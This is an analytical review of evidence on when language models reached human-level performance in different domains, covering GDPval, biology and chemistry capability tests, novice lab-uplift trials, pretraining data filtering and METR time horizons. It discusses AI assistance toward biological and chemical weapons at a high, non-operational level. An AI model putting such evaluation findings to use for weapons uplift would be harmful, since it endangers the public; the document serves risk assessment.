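*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested models on paid work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. The main comparison used 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Another professional in the occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

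Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, the best result had risen to 70.9%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*).

Ties matter when we interpret these scores. Epoch AI notes that the public results include one measure that counts only wins and another that adds ties. If a fraction $t$ of comparisons are ties and the model wins as often as it loses, its score with ties included is

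$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 10% ties, a model needs 55% to equal the experts, so Claude's 47.6% was slightly further from human level than it looks. If GPT-5.2's 70.9% includes ties, the model still outperformed the experts unless more than 42% of the comparisons were ties. So on this test, a model had passed the human experts overall by December 2025.

More recent scores mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, from a company that ranks models, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a fraction

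$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of comparisons, so a lead of 9 or 10 points means winning about 51%. The three models are practically equal, and the ratings don't show how far they are above a human professional.

Two other tests are similarly limited because they don't include a human score, so they can't show when models reached professional standards. On business workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a score of 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer office tasks, Astra leads Sol by about 90 Elo points, so it should win roughly 63% of their comparisons. Its analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

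### Why models trail in some occupations

GDPval results differ widely between occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in some, every model had a low win rate, while in others several models nearly matched the experts. The best models came close to the experts in the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors. Those sectors don't obviously have the most expert writing online. But nobody has measured how much training text covers each of the 44 occupations, and five tasks per occupation are too few to rank them reliably.

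Task length seems to matter. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. They also did worse with less context. When GPT-5's instructions were shortened to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, it often couldn't work out what was missing. An employee would usually know some of these details already or could ask a colleague.

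Working with files was another problem. About two thirds of the tasks came with at least one file, and some required slides, spreadsheets or video. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. New instructions to check its work removed the black squares, cut the share of faulty PowerPoint files to 64%, and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The instructions contained no professional knowledge, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts was unrelated to how much text each occupation has.

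Graders most often rejected work from Claude, Gemini and Grok because the models hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. These reasons also suggest that missing knowledge wasn't the main problem, though it may have contributed, since all the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

Some of the differences between occupations may also come from the graders. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work to the human's in 23% of their ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and most often rated it acceptable but weaker.

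*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a newer set of 83 tasks that could give a better view of the lagging occupations. It adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. A typical task takes an expert four hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GDPval by the same measure, and comes with six files instead of one. If models do worse on GDPWorks, researchers would need to account for those differences before blaming a lack of training text. The paper doesn't use the new tasks for its reported results.

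GDPval is poorly suited to detecting an effect of pretraining data share. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations that earn the most in each sector and do most of their work on a computer. They left out manual work and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private information or a company's own software. They also supplied the documents needed for each task, which reduces the need to recall rare facts. The test therefore largely omits the jobs in which a shortage of public text is most likely to hold models back. A model could match experts in all 44 occupations and still be far worse than a mechanic at servicing an uncommon machine.

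## Hazardous technical fields with little public documentation

GDPval left out jobs that depend heavily on unwritten or private knowledge. The sciences behind biological, chemical and nuclear weapons depend on both, and researchers have studied them closely because of the danger. A common argument is that language models can't easily master these fields because the most important know-how is unwritten, secret or rare online. If that is right, and data share determines when models reach human level, models should reach it unusually late in these fields.

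Models showed no obvious delay in reaching human level on written tests, and they now outscore experts in several areas of biology. The evidence for a delay comes mostly from laboratory work, where models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help.

### Unwritten and secret knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words. People usually learn it through practice or by working beside someone more experienced. For example, a biologist may see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to describe every sign. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that the hard part of dangerous biology is following instructions rather than finding them, because biologists see an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out.

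"Tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a shortage of text affects them differently. Some is bodily, such as a steady hand with a pipette, and a model that only gives advice doesn't need it. Some belongs to a community. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models can't currently reach this knowledge.

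Much of what people call tacit, though, is ordinary advice that nobody has bothered to write down, such as why a certain step keeps failing. For a model, such advice is like any other rare fact, and someone could add it to the training text. Other knowledge is missing because it is secret. Governments have documented nuclear weapons thoroughly but keep the documents off the web.

### Tests of practical laboratory knowledge

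In 2025, Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing at random would get at most about one question in 16 right.

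The newest scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compared 13 open models on the 107 questions that don't require images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and experts scored 21.1%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap in knowledge look larger than it is. If every question had six statements, each judged independently, an expert who judged 77% of statements correctly would get 21% of the questions right, while a model that judged 91% correctly would get 57%.

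Reflection AI gave the same models three other biology tests:

| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert score | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory work | 200 | 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | 31% | 48.3% to 61% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | Up to 56.4% |
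| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Up to 47.9% |

The first two rows allow a rough test of the effect of data share. Routine molecular biology almost certainly has far more public text than work with dangerous pathogens. Yet the models' scores were about the same on both tests, as were the experts' scores. The most likely explanation is transfer, since many laboratory methods are the same whether or not the organism is dangerous.

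These tests can include only knowledge that an expert could put into words. The results are good evidence that models know a lot of seldom-written advice, but they can't show whether models have knowledge that nobody can write down. The tests also cover only open models. Outsiders can't easily test some commercial models because their developers restrict questions on the subject. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

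OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific tried to test unwritten knowledge with unpublished multiple-choice questions. The answers were meant to be obscure to anyone who hadn't tried the procedures or didn't know people in the field. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. Because the questions were unpublished, the models are unlikely to have trained on them, but they could have ruled out some wrong options by reasoning.

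The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports results for open-ended questions, which don't have this weakness. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first reached AISI's expert baseline in 2024 and had since exceeded it by up to 60%. They were also up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. AISI puts the baselines at 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry, but also writes that biology PhD holders average 40% to 50%. Models surpassed the experts in biology first, with chemistry "fast catching up".

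Models therefore reached this standard in biology in the same year that GPT-4o passed CFA Level III. The two standards aren't equivalent, but the dates don't suggest that models acquired written knowledge of biology much later than written knowledge of finance.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. CB-2 is closer to a test of human-level ability, because CB-1 measures help to a beginner and doesn't set an expert score to match.

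In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In June, it had said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

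Anthropic repeated the broader warning in an October filing for a share offering. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the company as telling investors that its most capable models had shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons.

These are judgments by the company that sells the models, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the assessment depends heavily on tests with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 it could find was from May 2026.

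One result from tests with people suggests that models still fall short of the best experts. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic found PhD-level scientists worked faster and wrote better experimental plans with its models than with the internet alone, but that every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail.

The nuclear field is even harder to assess because public expert comparisons like those in biology are hard to find for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on software that flags worrying nuclear questions. The agency had to keep some information classified even from Anthropic, so the two tested the software with invented prompts. Secrecy may well hold models back most in this field, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring the effect.

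### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no technical instruction. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block hazardous questions.

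Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no models. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the internet group's observed rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

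They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

People with models did get further before failing. Their completion rate was higher than that of people without models on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the gap could be due to chance.

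Biologists had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the beginners managed it without a model. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Some failures therefore came from mistakes in information that text can express. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn part of laboratory work better by watching someone do it.

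Both groups could use the web, so the trial measured only what models added to it. Completion rates might have been low because the web lacks some essential knowledge, or because eight weeks is too short for a beginner. A third group, taught by an experienced biologist, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Other studies found larger benefits, mostly in planning and computer work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with models often matched or exceeded experts on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In a test that AISI checked in a laboratory, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's internal studies also found that beginners can succeed at hard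 laboratory tasks with a model.

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 becoming available near the end of the trial. The 2026 models are much stronger, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of them, so the 1.4-fold estimate is best read as applying to the models of mid-2025.

### Deleting the text before training

Some researchers have tested the effect of data share directly by comparing models trained with and without hazardous text in their pretraining data. They can use the same test for every model, whereas a comparison of professions uses a different test for each profession.

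*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Its stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This deleted about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the number of training tokens the same.

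The researchers tested the models on a public set of four-option questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The unfiltered model got about 50% right, but always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore also used a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

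The filter caused no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models remained much weaker on the filtered subject even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

The filtered models performed well, however, when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to understand them, so it does little to stop a model from using a hazardous document that a user or search program provides.

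Anthropic's own experiment produced a much smaller drop. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The filter thus eliminated a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

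$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Performance on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The unfiltered model knew so little that its score could fall by only 8.7 points, so the experiment can't show how much a strong model would forget. Choosing which documents to filter out was also difficult. When the researchers added the classifier that did best on artificial examples as a second check, the filter didn't improve and harmful knowledge rose slightly. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost ability a user could restore by supplying information or fine-tuning the model.

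A third study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medicine as a harmless test case and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters performed in medicine as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computation. The difference in accuracy would be far less dramatic, because performance improves slowly as computation grows. More importantly, the filter was more effective on larger models. If general ability could make up for missing text, the disadvantage should have shrunk as models grew.

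Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that training on text in a domain causes models to learn its facts, as the threshold law predicts. But they used small models, and their results may not fully extend to commercial ones. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open models. Yet one of these, gpt-oss-120b, scored at least 48.3% on the test about dangerous pathogens in Reflection AI's comparison, as did the other 12 models, while the experts scored 31%.

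OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it removed, so perhaps the filter was too narrow to affect this test. The model may also have learned what it needed from ordinary biology. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A filter can remove an isolated fact more easily than a skill built from common methods.

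### Why cybersecurity is different

Cybersecurity is also hazardous, but models have two advantages in it. Programmers publish enormous amounts of code, tutorials and descriptions of past flaws. A computer can also check whether an attack on a test system worked, so a model can practise through reinforcement learning and correct its own mistakes during a task.

Models' results in cybersecurity have been clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, and that it scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws. In the same assessment, Anthropic had to make a difficult judgment about the model's biological abilities, because nobody can test the model's advice by running a biology experiment thousands of times in a few minutes.

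Cybersecurity has both more text and faster feedback than biology, so comparing the two fields can't show how much data share matters. Comparing different kinds of work within biology is more informative. Beginners using models often reached expert level on computer tasks but rarely completed the laboratory sequence in Hong and colleagues' study. If both kinds of work have roughly similar amounts of text, the laboratory's physical work and slow feedback probably explain much of the gap. That conclusion is tentative, since the studies used different tasks and participants.

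### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, is the best-known defender of the view that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she discusses failures even in well-funded state programmes. *Bio hazards* also reports her argument that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, which fits her concern. Over the same weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

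*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument from individuals to organisations. A weapons programme has to connect many stages of work and keep a team functioning, and success at one stage is poor evidence that the whole programme will succeed. Tests of single questions or tasks largely fail to measure this difficulty.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue instead that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite past efforts to document difficult procedures in biology and a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work. They conclude that a model can put into words much of what a technical project needs to succeed. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise thinks that models can substitute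 for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

The cases on both sides are selective. We can't infer from a few successes by people without formal training how many others tried and failed, and state programmes failed for reasons besides missing skills. The more useful disagreement is about how much of the unwritten knowledge people could write down. Adding text would help a great deal if most of it is unrecorded advice, some of which models can already infer from related fields, but much less if most of it is bodily skill or the shared judgment of a working group.

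Some tacit knowledge may be easier to write down than it looks. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how models can analyze experts' decisions and put the knowledge behind them into words, including knowledge that the experts struggle to explain. But the method requires records of those decisions, and a secret or poorly documented field may have few.

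War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes a middle position. It criticises the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy as too dismissive of the danger, and argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks. But it doesn't expect these tools to invent entirely new viruses or to replace the materials and manufacturing that the work requires.

Both sides also need to specify whom the model is helping. A beginner lacks laboratory skill as well as information, while a trained scientist already has much of that skill and may lack only information from a neighbouring specialty. A trial of beginners therefore can't show how much a model would help scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users Anthropic blocked in one recent case were scientists.

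## Whether domains reached human level together or in order of data share

Language models reached human level in no clear order by amount of text, either across the professional exams or across the hazardous fields. This would be strong evidence against the data-share explanation if it predicted a ten-year delay for domains with less text, but a six-month delay would be easy to overlook.

### How long the delay should be

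The threshold law gives a rough estimate. Facts $R$ times rarer need a model $R^{1/b}$ times larger, where Gu and colleagues put $b$ between 1.152 and 1.283. If the largest models grow by a factor of $g$ each year, the delay in years is

$$T=\frac{\ln R}{b\,\ln g}$$

Suppose that the facts in one domain are 100 times rarer than those in another. Models then have to become 36 to 55 times larger before they learn the rarer facts. If size tripled every year, that would take about 3.3 to 3.6 years. The tripling is an assumption, since the leading developers keep their models' sizes secret, and other assumptions change the answer a lot:

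| Case | Gap in frequency | Growth in size per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100-fold | 3-fold | 3.3 to 3.6 years |
| Transfer from the common domain | 34-fold | 3-fold | 2.5 to 2.8 years |
| Better data for the rare domain | 10-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 to 1.8 years |
| Slower growth | 100-fold | 2-fold | 5.2 to 5.8 years |
| Slower growth and better data | 10-fold | 2-fold | 2.6 to 2.9 years |

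The transfer case uses an earlier invented example, in which English text was worth twice as much to a small language as that language's own text. Transfer probably helps less than this with isolated facts and more with skills. In the cases with better data, a developer repeats or rewrites the domain's text so that each fact appears ten times as often.

Model size may have grown more slowly. On Li's obscure questions, GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5, released about three years later, scored 82.6%. Among open models, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, so the difference corresponds to a model about 7.6 times larger, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Each size estimate could be off by a factor of three, even before allowing for refusals.

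Scores didn't rise steadily either. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2%, but the later GPT-5.1 scored 68.7%, about the same as GPT-4. In a domain that depends on rare facts, models could reach a human score with one release and drop below it with a later one.

Training longer on the same mixture is unlikely to shorten the delay. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, halving the biographies' share at first roughly doubled the training a model needed to learn them. As the share fell further, the training needed grew exponentially or faster. Recall also jumped suddenly in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, as it did in the smallest models they tested. That makes the law more plausible for large models, though the leading ones are probably hundreds of times larger.

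A domain that depends mostly on reasoning could catch up sooner. Li cites the Densing Law, an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, 18 to 20 months of better training methods would improve a model of fixed size as much as making it 36 to 55 times larger. Li's own results suggest that recall of obscure facts doesn't improve this way.

Li also tracked what successive models could recall about one rare subject, Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 three other models could name challenges from several years. This fits a threshold that falls as models improve, but the later models may also have trained on newer text with more about the contest.

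### Why scores in different domains rise together

The best evidence for a common cause is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first sum captures nearly all the variation, a single number per model can predict all its scores fairly well.

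One study analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language understanding. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the tests, while the other two gave more weight to mathematics and programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute ($R^2$ above 0.9).

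The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from the assumption that one number is enough. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each test. If $C$ is a model's capability, $D$ a test's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of its curve, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The index fits most scores well, but the common factor is weaker across a broader set of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the index explained only about half the variation. Epoch AI filled many gaps in the data with estimates from similar entries, so the exact share is uncertain.

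Release dates inflate these results. Imagine two tests of completely unrelated skills, both of which developers improve every year. Newer models will do better on both, so the scores will be correlated even though neither skill helps with the other. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance in each test's scores that comes from release date, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from everything else, the correlation is

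$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With models from many years, $\sigma_t$ might be three times $\sigma_e$, which gives a correlation of 0.9. With models from a single season, $\sigma_t$ might be half of $\sigma_e$, which gives a correlation of 0.2.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own comparison of benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The median was 0.68 for pairs of tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. The slightly higher correlation within categories is consistent with ability not being completely general.

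Model size also explains part of the correlation between task scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) took 19 sets of reasoning tasks and removed the part of each score that was predictable from model size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

Kearns also found that a standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. An analysis that took model size into account gave three sizeable factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. But an analysis that ignored size and allowed for the S-shaped curve gave almost the same three factors. The dominance of a single factor may therefore come partly from treating scores as if they rose in a straight line.

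Models could reach human level in two domains years apart even if their scores in the two were perfectly correlated. Suppose every model does as well in ferret medicine as the best models did in human medicine three years earlier. Ranking the models by either subject would give the same order, and a factor analysis would find a single general ability but not the three-year lag. These analyses also use popular tests, few of which cover subjects with hardly any public text. The analyses show that something improves models in many domains together, but not when models reached the human score in each one.

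### How long a task models can complete

A better way to look for lags is to put performance in different domains on a scale that relates to people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time that tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, METR assumes that its chance of success is

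$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With METR's typical value of 0.6, a model with a horizon of one hour would complete about 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Other groups have since measured them for more kinds of task. UK AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how models perform when they answer without first reasoning in writing. For software and research tasks, METR has published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026) and a growth rate for the whole series of models since 2019 (METR, 2026).

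| Kind of task | Horizon | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025 | 2 to 6 months | METR |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same | METR |
| Driving, with Tesla's system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months | METR |
| Software and research | 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 days since 2019 | METR |
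| Cybersecurity, 80% success | Not directly comparable | 4.7 months since late 2024 | UK AISI |
| Tasks without written reasoning | Not directly comparable | 246 to 387 days, depending on the category | *Think Fast* |

When two domains improve at the same rate from different starting points, one trails the other by a constant amount of time. A 40- to 100-fold gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. METR therefore puts computer use about two years behind software and mathematics. Driving is improving much more slowly, so its lag would grow.

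These results are evidence against the idea that models reach a given level in every domain at once, but they don't show that data share sets the order. In one of the two benchmarks for computer use, more than three quarters of the failures its creators examined involved clicking in the wrong place. Web text can't teach a model much about where to click, so missing training data might explain these failures. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, where they could read a page's contents as text.

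The levels are also rough. For many tasks, METR had no record of how long people take. One of its researchers timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and estimated the length of programming problems from his own interview practice. Even for software, where the measurements are best, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of this size could easily account for a twofold gap, but not easily for a 40-fold one.

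More recent figures don't show whether the lags have shrunk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still predicts that horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across paid work. It also says its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that the strongest models of 2026 have approached. UK AISI found that two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better in cybersecurity than its trend predicted. Researchers would need longer software tasks to tell whether the gap between software and other domains is growing.

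A model's time horizon also doesn't show when it reached human level. A model that completes half of all two-hour tasks may not have matched the people whose times set the task lengths, because they might complete nearly all of them.

### Comparing data share with crossing dates

A direct test would rank domains by their share of pretraining data and by the date models reached human level, then check whether the two orders match. Among the professions covered earlier, only medicine, law and finance have both a dated pass and a rough measure of their share, which comes from Wettig and colleagues' web crawl.

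Models passed the medical licensing questions in 2022, and the bar exam and CFA Level I in March 2023. Here are the rank correlations for these three points, where 1 would mean that models passed first in the field with the most text:

| Version of the crawl | Fields from most to least text | With CFA Level I | With CFA Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| After basic cleaning | Finance, health, law | 0 | −0.5 |
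| After either quality filter | Health, finance, law | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The result depends entirely on which text and which finance exam we choose. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because three fields can come in only six orders, so a random order would have a one-in-six chance of matching.

Programming languages and human languages provide more data points, but these show how good models were in each language, not when they reached human level. For the nine programming languages that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the number of public repositories and the share of problems solved works out at 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for o3-mini. Most of that correlation comes from the languages at the extremes. Among the five languages from R to Racket, it is only 0.5 for o3-mini. For human languages, the correlation between translation scores and the logarithm of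 web share is 0.86.

If models improve at about the same speed in every language, they will reach any fixed score later in the languages where they score lower today. That makes the language results decent indirect evidence that models reach human level in order of data share. The argument is harder to extend to professions, because their tests aren't translations of one another.

To test this properly, researchers would need each profession's share of a model's actual training mixture, and human scores at the same rank within each profession. They would also have to give every test to the same series of models. Around 30 domains would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.5 most of the time, provided some of them had very little text.

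Researchers could start with OLMo, because its developers publish the full training text. Its models may not reach professional standards in many fields, but researchers could set a lower human standard and record when each version reached it.

### How release dates hide a sequence

Models seemed to reach human level in several professions together in March 2023, but this is weak evidence against an order by data share because the expected delays between fields are short. The field of law had about 40% as much text as finance in the cleaned crawl. If legal facts are rarer in the same proportion, and models triple in size every year, the threshold law predicts a delay of only about eight months. Even the widest gap among the three fields, a 6.5-fold difference between health and law after the FineWeb-Edu filter, would cause a delay of only 16 to 18 months.

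Delays this short can disappear between releases. Suppose a developer brings out a major model every $\Delta$ months, and steady progress would have taken models past the human score in two domains $s$ months apart. If $s$ is smaller than $\Delta$ and the timing of releases is random, the chance that both domains cross with the same release is

$$1-\frac{s}{\Delta}$$

If releases are a year apart, two domains that reach human level eight months apart have a one in three chance of appearing to reach it in the same release. For domains two months apart, the chance is five in six.

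A large jump in model size can also make domains reach human level together. A model ten times larger than the last has a threshold frequency 14 to 19 times lower, so two domains whose facts differ in frequency by less than that could both cross the threshold with the new model.

The choice of human standard can also matter more than the choice of domain. In law, models took about 29 months to go from a bare pass to the average student's grades, while the first passes in medicine, law and CFA Level I came within about 15 months of each other. Raising the standard in law would therefore change a chart of when models reached human level in each profession more than halving the legal text in their training data would.

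### What else could determine the order

At least three other things could explain why models reach human level in one domain before another: how easily a computer can check the work, how high the human score is, and how much developers invest in the domain. All of them vary between professions along with data share. Here are some results that fit each explanation and some that don't:

| Explanation | Fits | Doesn't fit |
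|---|---|---|
| Data share | Models do better in Python than in Racket, and in Spanish than in Yoruba | GPT-4 did badly in English literature and contest programming |
| Ease of checking | Agents solved nearly all the Brainfuck problems once they could run code | Computer use trails software, though software can score both |
| Height of the human score | Models passed law exams years before they matched average students | The same problems are harder for models in rarer languages |
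| Developers' investment | Claude does unusually well at the kinds of work Anthropic has emphasised | GPT-4 passed many exams that OpenAI hadn't trained it for |

The evidence for data share is strongest in comparisons between programming languages, where neither the human standard nor the way answers are checked can explain the gap. Investment might explain it, since model developers have more customers who use Python, but it can't easily explain the near-zero scores in Gleam.

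Ease of checking is the best explanation when the amount of text stays the same, as in the Brainfuck tests. METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually easy to score, which makes it easy to improve models' performance on them through reinforcement learning. It found one of the fastest doubling times, about three months, in contest mathematics, where every answer is a whole number.

Drug development is at the other extreme. A researcher at a leading AI company said in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that proving a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory tests. A model can't get much practice when feedback takes that long.

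Some easily checked tasks are harder than others. A program can score chess, Go and poker instantly, but computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR attributes the delay in Go to its much larger number of possible positions. None of those programs was a language model, so web text can't explain the order either.

The effect of the human score is easiest to see on a single test. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, a model reaches a human score $H$ when its capability is

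$$C=D+\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{H}{1-H}$$

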